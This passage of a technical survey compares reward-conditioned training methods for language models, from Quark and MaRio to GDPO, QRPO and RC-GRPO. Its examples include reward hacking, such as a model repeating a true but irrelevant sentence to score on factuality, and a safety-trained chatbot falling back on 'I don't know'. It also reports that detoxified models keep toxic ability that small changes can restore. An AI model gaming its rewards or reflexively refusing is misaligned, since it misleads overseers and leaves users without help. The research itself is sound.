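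The product baseline multiplies the rewards and runs ordinary Quark. Two filtering baselines also train repeatedly on new samples, but without tokens or a KL penalty. One keeps every sample with a correct answer, and the other also requires minimum scores for plausibility, diversity and consistency. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five sets of questions:

| Method | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | NumerSense | QASC |
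|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.64 | 76.99 | 63.65 | 46.23 | 58.64 |
| Product of rewards | 62.01 | 79.53 | 61.65 | 50.75 | 57.88 |
| Filter on correctness | 61.57 | 79.53 | 65.86 | 51.76 | 57.78 |
| Filter on all four rewards | 61.35 | 76.45 | 56.63 | 46.73 | 57.02 |
| Classic MaRio | 60.26 | 79.89 | 66.06 | 55.28 | 60.15 |
| Additive MaRio | 65.07 | 78.99 | 65.55 | 54.27 | 59.61 |

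A version of MaRio has the highest accuracy on every set, but some leads are tiny. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 458 questions. Additive MaRio therefore answered 34 more questions correctly than the supervised model and 14 more than the product baseline. The standard error of these differences is about 3 percentage points, so the improvement over supervised fine-tuning is probably real, but the lead over the product baseline could be due to chance. Classic MaRio did worse than the product baseline on StrategyQA and better on the other four sets.

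On every set, filtering on all four rewards did worse than filtering on correctness alone. Each extra condition discards more samples, which may have left too few to train on. MaRio instead keeps a sample that fails on one reward and labels it accordingly.

Training on a single reward sometimes worked as well as MaRio. On QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physics, Quark reached 81.88% accuracy with correctness as its only reward, compared with 79.89% for Classic MaRio. In Ramnath and colleagues' table for OpenBookQA, training on consistency alone or correctness alone also improved all four measures over supervised fine-tuning, although they state that only MaRio did.

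Human raters preferred MaRio's explanations to the supervised model's. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose only MaRio's explanation for 83.15% of questions on StrategyQA, 75.3% on QuaRel, 71.49% on OpenBookQA, 67.44% on NumerSense and 66.6% on QASC. On OpenBookQA, they also preferred MaRio to the correctness filter, by 69.65% to 22.88%. These ratings are good evidence that training on the rewards improved the explanations, but not that separate tokens are better than a product of the rewards, because the raters didn't compare MaRio with the product baseline.

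### Rewards that leave a gap

Ramnath and colleagues also tried to make the StrategyQA explanations more factual. A specialised fact checker worked well but needed a web request for every score, which was too slow for a loop that repeatedly scores new samples, so they instead asked FLAN-T5-XXL, a larger language model, whether each explanation was factually correct. They used its probability of "yes" as the reward.

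The model learned to exploit this weaker reward by repeating itself. To explain whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. The statement is probably not penalized much because it is true, but it is irrelevant to swimming.

Adding diversity as another reward produced incomplete explanations. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, the model only defined hypothermia. Such explanations could get a higher score under the diversity formula. If punctuation is ignored, the repeated sentence about the snow leopard scores (6/11) · (6/10) · (6/9) = 0.22. Writing it only once raises the score to 1 without adding any information.

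An explanation can score well on factuality and diversity without answering the question, so improving both scores didn't help. Using a separate token for each reward can keep the rewards apart, but it can't train the model for a quality that none of them measures. MaRio's consistency reward partly fills this gap, because a definition that doesn't point to the right answer should score poorly.

### STEER

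In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) compared one token with several more directly. They trained GPT-2 large to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, including the Bible, song lyrics and Twitter posts. They scored style strength, fluency and similarity of meaning from 0 to 1, and multiplied the three to get an overall score.

They had no collection of matching sentences in different styles, and their starting model was a paraphraser that tended to remove style. Its own samples would therefore have given Quark few good examples. To create better ones, they combined the paraphraser with two other language models while it wrote:

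P(next token) ∝ P_paraphraser · (P_target / P_source)^α

P_target comes from a model trained on the desired style and P_source from one trained on the original style. A token more typical of the desired style becomes more probable, and α sets how strongly. This is the DExperts method, a baseline in Quark's toxicity experiment. Hallinan and colleagues generated many rewrites, scored them, and kept the best 200,000 for each style, or 2.2 million in total.

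In the offline stage, they used this collection as the data pool and trained the model on it with reward tokens. In the online stage, the model generated its own rewrites and added them to the pool, as in the usual loop. The offline stage gave the model enough skill for its own samples to be useful.

STEER's average overall score was 34.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 14.7 with ten examples in its prompt, although it had 226 times as many parameters. STEER had the advantage of training on the scores used in the test, but Hallinan and colleagues report that metrics they didn't use in training also supported their main findings.

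Hallinan and colleagues also asked three language-technology experts to rate 330 rewrites for fluency and how well they preserved meaning. The experts didn't rate style, which the researchers considered too hard for people unfamiliar with the target styles, so those scores came from the classifier. GPT-3 preserved meaning much better than STEER, but STEER had a higher combined score because its style scores were higher. The human ratings therefore don't independently confirm STEER's main advantage.

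The main version of STEER uses three reward tokens, one for each scorer. In a separate test, Hallinan and colleagues compared it with a version that uses a single token for the product, after 15,000 training steps:

| Reward tokens | Overall score | Style strength | Fluency | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the product | 19.9 | 42.8 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| Three, one per score | 27.4 | 47.0 | 83.6 | 71.5 |

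Three tokens did better than one on every measure, including the product that the single-token version was trained to maximise. Hallinan and colleagues credit the more detailed information about each sample. Another possible explanation is that requesting three top tokens is stricter, since together they usually select a smaller share of the pool than one does. Running the single-token version with many more bins would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also stops at 15,000 steps, so three tokens may only speed up learning.

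### Scores written into the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses numeric scores instead of bins. It rescales every reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then writes each reward's score into the prompt, rounded to one decimal place. It fine-tunes Llama-2 7B, a Meta language model, to produce the response that earned those scores, using only the ordinary fine-tuning loss with no KL penalty.

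In the offline stage, they trained on existing responses, such as conversations with an assistant that they scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. Few of these responses scored well on both, so they added an online stage. For 20,000 prompts, they requested the maximum score on every reward except one, for which they picked a random value. They scored the model's responses and kept those that reached the 70th percentile on at least one reward. If two rewards were independent, this rule would keep 51% of responses, whereas requiring the 70th percentile on both would keep 9%.

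A user sets the importance of each reward with weights that add up to 1, and the program turns these weights into requested scores. Yang and colleagues request the maximum score for any reward with at least an equal share of the weight, and lower scores for the others. For two rewards that range from −4 to 4, equal weights of 0.5 give requests of 4 and 4, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 4 and 0.8. A simple linear rule would turn equal weights into requests of 0 and 0, which is average text on both. In their tests, Yang and colleagues' rule worked better than the linear one.

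The request for 4 and 4 may not match any response in the data. Quark's bins avoid this risk when there is only one reward, but numeric requests still carry it. Yang and colleagues see an advantage in allowing such requests, since a model trained on numbers might reach scores above those it has seen. In their single-reward test, the model did score higher when asked for higher scores. They acknowledge the risk that a user could also request a low harmlessness score.

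Rewards-in-Context compares its method with PPO trained on a weighted sum of rewards, which needs a separate model for each set of weights, and with Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages their parameters. The method offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than either, and further online rounds improved them. It took 153 GPU hours with two online rounds, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for PPO. The PPO figure covers five models at about 295 hours each, so a developer who needs only one trade-off would save about half of PPO's computing time rather than 90%.

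### Several rewards in current reinforcement learning

Many developers now add up their rewards and train with GRPO. For each group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can hide differences, just as multiplying the rewards does.

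Suppose the model writes two answers, and two rewards each give 0 or 1. GRPO turns totals of 0 and 1 into −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same result for totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer now satisfies both rewards. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) rescales each reward separately before adding them, so totals of 0 and 2 become −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the results across the whole batch. MaRio's separate sorting also puts each reward on its own scale before combining them, but it uses ranks from the whole pool instead of scores for one prompt.

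GDPO still adds the rewards, so some differences between answers disappear. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But the rescaled scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights they cancel, and the model learns nothing from the group.

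In experiments, GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy at calling software tools when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. Other papers have begun to use GDPO, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators.

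An easy reward can dominate a hard one under either method. When Liu and colleagues rewarded mathematics answers for being correct and for staying within 4,000 tokens, the model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length to a half made little difference. Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new length reward is the product of the two original rewards, so multiplication can be useful when one quality is worthless without another. A similar rule might have helped with MaRio's incomplete explanations, for example by rewarding diversity only when the explanation supported the correct answer.

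Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, returned to something closer to reward tokens. Their method, PRISM, learns a prefix for each reward, which is a short series of vectors added to the prompt. It also learns one negative prefix for answers that fail on any reward. To choose each token, the program runs the same model once with every prefix and combines the raw scores for the next token:

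z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

The weights α set the importance of each reward, and γ sets how strongly the negative prefix counts against a token. Users can change these weights without retraining. Training on failures changes only the negative prefix, whereas training on Quark's low-reward bins updates all the model's parameters.

On science questions, PRISM's overall score was 62.7 with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of that gain came from following the required format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, correct formatting rose from 26% to 81%, while accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The 8.0-point lead that Liang and colleagues report with a Qwen model of the same size seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Their GPQA average of 58.45 should be 47.62 by the calculation used in the other rows, which reduces the lead to 2.6 points. With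 a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lead over the best alternative was 0.6 points.

Liang and colleagues also trained GRPO on sums and products of the rewards, and neither was consistently better. The product scored higher with the DeepSeek model (44.4 to 41.4), and the sum scored higher with the smaller Qwen model (63.2 to 54.3). PRISM avoids this choice, but with three rewards it needs about four times the computation per generated token. MaRio's extra reward tokens add almost no computation.

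## How have later methods changed the loop?

MaRio, STEER and Rewards-in-Context put the reward in the prompt, as Quark does, and differ mainly in how many rewards they include and in what form. Other methods change different parts of the loop, such as which parameters are trained, what the scorer measures, or how a score becomes a training signal. Only some of these keep the reward tokens.

### A small model that steers a large one

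Quark changes all of a model's parameters. This is expensive for a very large model, and impossible for outsiders when the developer offers the model only through an online service. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, whose first author also led the Quark paper, left the large model frozen and trained a small second model, the adapter, to correct it. To choose each token, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities:

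p(y_t | y_<t) = p₀(y_t | y_<t) · p_φ(y_t | y_<t) / Z

Here p₀ is the frozen model, p_φ is the adapter with parameters φ, and Z makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. The two models must share a vocabulary. In the invented example "The driver was", the frozen model gives "late", "kind" and "stupid" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the adapter gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the combined probabilities are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. An adapter that gave every word the same probability would leave the frozen model's probabilities unchanged.

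The training loop samples text from the combined model, scores it, and updates only φ. Running GPT-3 for every sample would cost too much, so a smaller model replaces it during training. This is either a model from the same family or one fine-tuned on GPT-3's output (distillation). After training, the adapter is used with GPT-3 itself.

For toxicity, the large model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and the adapter started as GPT-2 large. Lu, Brahman and colleagues tried both an ordinary GPT-2 and a distilled stand-in:

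| Method applied to GPT-3 | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.197 | 10.65 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 0.208 | 0.145 | 17.83 |
| DAPT | 0.254 | 0.176 | 20.19 |
| DExperts | 0.223 | 0.112 | 23.41 |
| IPA, ordinary GPT-2 as stand-in | 0.150 | 0.056 | 10.34 |
| IPA, distilled GPT-3 as stand-in | 0.101 | 0.028 | 12.68 |

The adapter trained with ordinary GPT-2 cut GPT-3's toxicity probability by 72%, even though its training used neither GPT-3 nor GPT-3's output. Training with the distilled stand-in instead raised the reduction to 86%, with some loss of fluency. In human comparisons on 100 prompts, raters found the distilled version less toxic than plain GPT-3 18% of the time and more toxic 5% of the time.

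IPA also works on GPT-2 large itself, where it reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.138, compared with 0.196 for ordinary Quark. That comparison is less reliable because Lu, Brahman and colleagues took Quark's score from the 2022 paper. If they scored their own text with a later version of the Perspective API, the update could explain part of the gap.

They used Quark to train the adapter in their main experiments, but Quark's tokens weren't essential. With GPT-2 large as the frozen model, they compared three training algorithms, including NLPO, a variant of PPO designed for text:

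| Training algorithm | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 |
| NLPO | 0.136 | 0.032 | 12.13 |

PPO and NLPO use no reward tokens and did about as well as Quark, so the improvement must come from something the three runs share. The reward and the adapter are the obvious candidates, but the multiplication may also contribute. When the adapter starts as a copy of the frozen model, multiplying their probabilities squares each one before any training. In the example, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after renormalization. This favours likely words in the same way as sampling at a lower temperature, and it could reduce rare toxic continuations by itself. A test with an untrained adapter would measure the effect, but the published tables don't include one.

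#### Keywords in order

IPA also helped on a task with a clear right answer, writing a sentence that contains every given keyword in the given order. GPT-3 succeeded 37.01% of the time when given only instructions and 45.70% with ten examples in its prompt. With an adapter trained using a distilled stand-in for GPT-3, it succeeded 88.54% of the time, above GPT-4's 84.81%. But human raters gave GPT-4's sentences a higher overall score, 2.96 out of 3 compared with 2.88.

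The distilled stand-in was necessary because ordinary GPT-2 couldn't do the task, so its samples would have contained almost nothing to reward. The same approach worked on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a 7-billion-parameter adapter, raising coverage (the share of sentences that met the requirement) from 28.73% to 81.49%.

Lu, Brahman and colleagues compare the $28.59 they spent on GPT-3 output for the stand-in with the $156.82 it cost to fine-tune GPT-3 directly. Fine-tuning also gave lower coverage, at 72.89%. But the $28.59 understates the cost of IPA because it leaves out the computing time for training the stand-in and the adapter.

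The reward was the product of coverage and a fluency score. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 90.75% but lowered fluency from 92.58 to 83.91. Other tasks had the same problem. A chatbot trained only for safety resorted to replies like "I don't know", and one trained only to be faithful to a source text often copied it word for word. Adding coherence and engagement to the reward reduced both problems.

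IPA runs two models for every token. On GPT-2 large, this takes 0.08 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.03 for a Quark model and 0.12 for DExperts. IPA also needs the large model's next-token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text, as GPT-4's did.

### Scoring explanations by their use to people

Toxicity classifiers and repetition counts score the text itself. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, instead trained a model to write explanations that help people answer questions. People answered a question alone, then again after reading the model's explanation. An explanation counted as useful if it changed a wrong answer to a right one, and as not useful if the second answer was wrong. If both answers were right, the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation had helped.

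By this definition, only 15.06% of T5-large's explanations for StrategyQA questions were useful, and 44.10% were not. Whether the model answered a question correctly was almost unrelated to whether its explanation was useful to people.

Quark needs far more scores than human volunteers can provide, so Joshi and colleagues built an automatic substitute called GEN-U. For each question, they collected about six related ones: rephrasings, versions with the opposite answer, and new questions that need similar reasoning. Two small T5 models answer these related questions, one with the explanation and one without it. Each related question then gives one of three scores:

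| Answer without the explanation | Answer with the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | −1 |

The explanation's reward is the most common score among its related questions. This reward can take only three values, so Joshi and colleagues gave each value its own fixed bin. This avoids the problem that tied scores cause in Quark's equal-sized bins. But because the top token always stands for a reward of 1, repeating the loop can supply more examples with that reward but can't raise the standard as the model improves.

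Good examples were also fairly scarce. The starting model's average reward on the test questions was −0.315, so at most about a third of its explanations could have received a reward of 1.

After training with Quark, human tests gave these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Useful explanations | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Explanations that were not useful | 44.10% | 40.20% |
| Unclear | 40.82% | 42.79% |
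| Model's own accuracy | 67.03% | 65.06% |

On the 458 test questions, these changes amount to nine more useful explanations, 18 fewer that were not useful, and nine fewer correct answers by the model. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives standard errors of about 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points for the changes in the first two rows, so both changes could be due to chance.

A weak reward is probably one reason for the small effect. GEN-U predicted human usefulness better than the model's accuracy did, with an association of 0.227 compared with 0.035 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model can score well on such a reward and still write explanations that don't help people.

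### Turning ranks into target probabilities

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, kept the idea of ranking samples but removed the tokens. Their method, QRPO, starts from the optimum for maximising reward under a reverse KL penalty, described in the section on the KL penalty. With p* for that optimum, taking logarithms gives

β · log [ p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

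The reward r on the right-hand side is known, but the normalising constant Z(x) is not, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. If Z(x) were known, training would be simple, since the program could calculate how much more or less probable each stored sample should become and adjust the model towards that target.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, avoids computing the constant Z(x) by training on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same Z(x), so it cancels when one answer's equation is subtracted from the other's. But a pair shows only which answer is better, not whether either is good.

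The constant also equals the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's samples, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. Estimating that average directly is infeasible for ordinary rewards because rare, very high scores dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples.

They solve this by replacing each reward with its rank, q(x, y), which is the share of the original model's samples for the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the scorer or the prompt, the ranks of the original model's own samples are spread evenly from 0 to 1, provided that ties are rare. The average then becomes an integral with an exact answer:

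Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β · log Z is 0.77. QRPO minimises the squared difference between each sample's target and its current value:

( q(x, y) − β · log Z − β · log [ p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] )²

Training therefore makes a text more probable if it ranks above 0.77 and less probable if it ranks below. The table compares the multipliers at the optimum with the idealised cut-off for Quark's top token in the first round, assuming one prompt, five bins and no KL penalty:

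| Rank among the original model's samples | Change in probability, Quark's top token | Change in probability, QRPO with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | × 0 | × 0.001 |
| 0.50 | × 0 | × 0.07 |
| 0.85 | × 5 | × 2.2 |
| 0.95 | × 5 | × 6.1 |
| 1.00 | × 5 | × 10 |

Both rules give a mean rank of 0.90, but QRPO departs slightly less from the original model (1.30 nats compared with 1.61) because it also distinguishes between samples within the top fifth.

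Ranking within each prompt also removes Quark's difficulty with hostile prompts. QRPO compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt, so 23% of the original model's replies to any prompt rank high enough to become more probable at β = 0.1. However, the program must generate and score reference samples for each prompt in advance. The experiments used between 1 and 20 per prompt.

QRPO can also learn from low-ranking samples without pushing their probability down indefinitely. Even the worst sample has a nonzero target, about 1/2,203 of its original probability at β = 0.1.

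#### Tests on chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using two starting models and two datasets. DPO and SimPO learn from preferred and rejected answers, and REBEL learns from the difference between two answers' rewards. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat answers, after a correction for length:

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
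|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads in every row except Mistral on UltraFeedback, where it ties with SimPO, though its lead over SimPO on Magpie-Air is small. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a solution passed, QRPO raised the average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Fine-tuning only on correct solutions, as in the filtering approach described earlier, lowered the average to 18.8%.

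The best chat results didn't rely on precise ranks. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used a single reference sample per prompt, so every rank was either 0 or 1. That dataset contains answers from a stronger model, and most of them were presumably better than the starting model's. More reference samples helped when the training answers came from the starting model, a setup closer to Quark's.

These experiments used a fixed dataset, so QRPO had no exploration step. If the model improves far beyond the original, nearly all its new samples will rank close to 1 and the ranks will no longer separate them. Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference model from time to time. Quark achieves something similar by sorting the whole pool again after each exploration. The experiments didn't compare QRPO with Quark, PPO or GRPO, so they don't show whether dropping the tokens or the exploration step is an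 improvement.

### Contrasting high and low groups

TabGRAA keeps the exploration step and changes the loss. *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training* (Long, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that generate table rows, such as artificial census records. Researchers use such rows when they can't share the real ones.

In each of five rounds, the model writes new rows, a scorer ranks them, and the program forms a high-reward group and a low-reward group. For each group, it averages β · log(p_θ/p₀) over the rows. Calling the averages H and L, the loss is

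σ(L − H)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Reducing this loss makes the high group more probable relative to the low group, with both measured against a fixed reference model. Quark instead makes both kinds of sample more probable, each after its own token.

Long and colleagues train a new classifier each round to tell real rows from generated ones, and use it as the scorer. If φ is the classifier's estimated probability that a row is real, the reward is 1 − 2|0.5 − φ|. The reward is 1 when φ is 0.5, which favors neither label, and 0.2 when φ is 0.9 or 0.1.

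TabGRAA raised the average similarity of individual columns to real data from 86.86 to 95.47 across five datasets. Extra training on real rows reached only 87.42, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. DPO, adapted to the same loop, reached 94.94, a difference from TabGRAA too small to be meaningful given the spread in the results. None of the three methods changed the similarity of correlations between columns by more than half a point.

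A control experiment on one dataset, Adult, tested whether the ranking mattered:

| Training on Adult | Wasserstein distance from real data (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0585 |
| Random scores | 0.0589 |
| Correct scores, random groups | 0.0564 |
| TabGRAA | 0.0278 |

This is good evidence that the rewards caused the improvement on Adult. Shuffling the reward tokens among the samples would be an easy way to run a similar control for Quark. But Adult may be an unusually favourable dataset. In a separate comparison of reward functions, the classifier reward reduced the distance by 34% on Adult and by less than 3% on each of the other four datasets.

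Long and colleagues also found a risk in retraining the scorer. When they trained it on the same generated rows that it then ranked, most of the distances from real data fell sharply, but the generated data revealed more about the real records. A membership-inference attack tries to tell which records were in the training data, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The attack's score rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on Adult and from 0.51 to 0.81 on Default, a dataset of credit records. Using separate rows for training and ranking kept it near 0.5. Quark's toxicity and sentiment scorers aren't trained on the samples they rank, but anyone who retrains a classifier inside the loop should use separate samples for training and ranking.

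The QRPO and TabGRAA papers do not cite Quark, so the two methods probably resemble it because they use common ideas about ranking and repeated sampling, not because they derive directly from it.

### Conditioning on rewards again

Reward tokens reappeared in *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for agents that call software tools over several turns of a conversation. The reward is either success or failure, so the method needs only two tokens, one for high reward and one for low. The training data combines successful expert examples with failed attempts from the model's own exploration. The matching token goes before each of the agent's turns, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the kind of behaviour the token indicates.

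Reward-conditioned training is the whole method in Quark, but *RC-GRPO* uses it to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model also becomes the reference for RC-GRPO's KL penalty. This keeps the agent close to a model that already responds to reward tokens, whereas Quark's penalty keeps its model close to one that was never trained on them.

A model that can succeed or fail on request could be useful for GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Requesting both high and low rewards would make groups with mixed rewards more likely.

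*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) replaces the token with a written comment. Unlike a bin number, a comment can distinguish an answer that is correct but too long from one that is short but partly wrong. Much as in Quark, the model first trains on existing answers and the feedback they received, then continues training online. The expected advantage is that a language model can already interpret comments and may be able to combine them in ways that never occurred in training, much as an image generator can draw an unfamiliar scene from familiar words.

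Comments also bring a new risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a model trained to respond to criticism may follow even wrong criticism. A reward token can also be wrong, but at test time the user of a Quark model always supplies the same top token, so no new comment can mislead the model.

None of these papers documents a current large model that uses quantile reward tokens, but some models may still use them, because developers often keep parts of their training methods private. The closest documented example is Meta's Llama 3 family. According to Matrenok and colleagues, Meta trained those models with several rounds of DPO, sampling new answers from the latest model and updating the reference model each time. This repeats sampling and training as Quark does, but uses pairs of answers instead of reward tokens.

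## Is the unwanted behaviour removed, or tied to a token?

Lu and colleagues describe Quark as a way to unlearn toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition. "Unlearning" has two meanings in machine learning, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

In the first sense, which the Quark paper uses, a model has unlearned a behaviour if it shows that behaviour less often in normal use. Model editing corrects a model's answers on particular facts, and Lu and colleagues describe their work as similar, but "for rewards rather than datapoints".

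In the second, a model has unlearned some data if it behaves as though it had never trained on them. A typical case is a request to remove someone's records, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the task as forgetting the data in such a request. The ideal check is to compare the model with another trained without those data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for models of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), after giving both models the same further training.

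Quark's results apply only to the first meaning. The toxicity scores show that the model rarely writes toxic text after the top reward token. Testing the second meaning would require a GPT-2 trained from scratch without toxic text. The second meaning hardly applies to repetition, because people rarely write in loops, so there is no obvious set of documents to forget.

### The low tokens during training

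The main reason to think the behaviour remains is that the loss also trains the model to write low-scoring text after r_1. After one round, a model that had learned this well would write toxic text more readily after r_1 than GPT-2 does with no token. The tokens would then switch the model between two ways of writing, both of which it still has.

However, Lu and colleagues also found that toxicity fell steadily during training in every bin, including the lowest-reward bin, r_1. The order of the bins never changed, with r_1 the most toxic and r_5 the least. They measured this on validation prompts, so the results presumably reflect new text conditioned on each reward token, not the contents of the data pool.

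Repeatedly sorting an improving pool would produce both results. In the earlier ten-sample example, a single exploration raised the average score in the lowest bin from 0.125 to 0.20 and in the middle bin from 0.575 to 0.79, even though no old sample had changed. The bins stay in order because each sort puts the lowest-scoring text in the lowest bin.

The effect grows over many rounds. The table below extends the earlier idealised loop to the lowest bin, under the same assumptions:

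| Round | Mean reward, lowest bin | Mean reward, top bin | Share of the lowest bin from the original model's worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.993 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.9999 | 6.25% |

By round 16, the pool contains so many good samples that three quarters of the lowest bin would have earned the top token in round 1. When conditioned on r_1, the model would write text from the original worst fifth only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for the original model with no token. The shift should be smaller in a real run, since learning is imperfect and the KL penalty limits the change. But the plot shows a shift in the same direction, so r_1 probably no longer reliably makes the model write the worst text.

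At any point in training, the same parameters produce more toxic text after r_1 than after r_5, with only that one token changed in the input, so the model still has some ability to write more toxic text. Low toxicity after r_5, the top token, therefore can't show that the model has lost that ability. Falling toxicity after r_1 can't show it either, because the model may be able to write text that none of its tokens currently prompts it to write.

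### Deleting the low tokens

Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could erase the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before releasing a model, so that users couldn't request the toxic bins. They present this as an advantage over some other reward-based methods. They concede that it wouldn't fully solve the problem, but expect less unwanted behaviour because tokens and rewards are highly correlated in their experiments. They don't report testing the deletion.

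The correlation is weak support for this, because it shows that the model writes worse text after low tokens than after high ones, but not what it writes when the low tokens are unavailable. Erasing their embeddings removes only a tiny fraction of the parameters and leaves the rest of the network, which training adjusted to respond to those tokens, unchanged. A user who always puts r_5 before the prompt would get essentially the same text after the erasure.

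Measuring the trained model's output without a token would be more useful. Lu and colleagues evaluated the finished model only with the top token. Their ablation without tokens doesn't measure this, because it trained a separate model that never had any. In standard Quark, every training example begins with a reward token, so the model's behaviour without one depends on how it generalises. It might write as it does after r_5, like the average of the pool, or more like the original GPT-2. This matters because a user can easily forget the token.

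The Quark paper also didn't measure toxicity after further fine-tuning, though released models are commonly fine-tuned. One could test this by fine-tuning the Quark model and the original GPT-2 on the same harmless data, then comparing their toxicity with and without the top token. If the gap between the two models closed, Quark's effect would be fragile even for users who weren't trying to undo it.

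### Evidence from inside GPT-2

The closest evidence about what detoxification does inside a model comes from DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made about 24,600 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences and used them to train GPT-2 medium with DPO. After training, the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

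Before DPO training, Lee and colleagues located sets of weights that make insults and swear words more probable when active. DPO left these weights almost unchanged. Small changes elsewhere in the network together shifted its internal state, which made the toxic weights less active. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model's earlier capabilities are "not removed, but rather bypassed". To check this, they made a small adjustment to the trained network, with no new training, and toxicity returned to 0.458. This reversal is stronger evidence of bypassing than the similarity of the weights, since small changes to weights can have large effects.

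*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, corrected part of this account. The team studied four models, including GPT-2 medium. They copied the post-DPO activity of selected neurons into the original model and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. The 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for 24% of the drop in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from slight shifts across the network, with just over half of the neurons moving away from toxicity and the others towards it.

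Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", so small disturbances in many parts of the network could bring them back. They agree with the earlier paper that the capability survives, but they no longer trace the effect to a few neurons.

Both papers suggest that the pressure to stay near the original model spreads the change so thinly. Quark's KL penalty applies similar pressure, so a Quark model may have the same weakness. It may not, though, because Quark uses a different loss and its model has to write several kinds of text on request. Comparing the weights of Quark models trained with and without the penalty would test whether the penalty is responsible, since Lu and colleagues found that both versions removed about the same amount of toxicity.

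### Do forgotten answers return?

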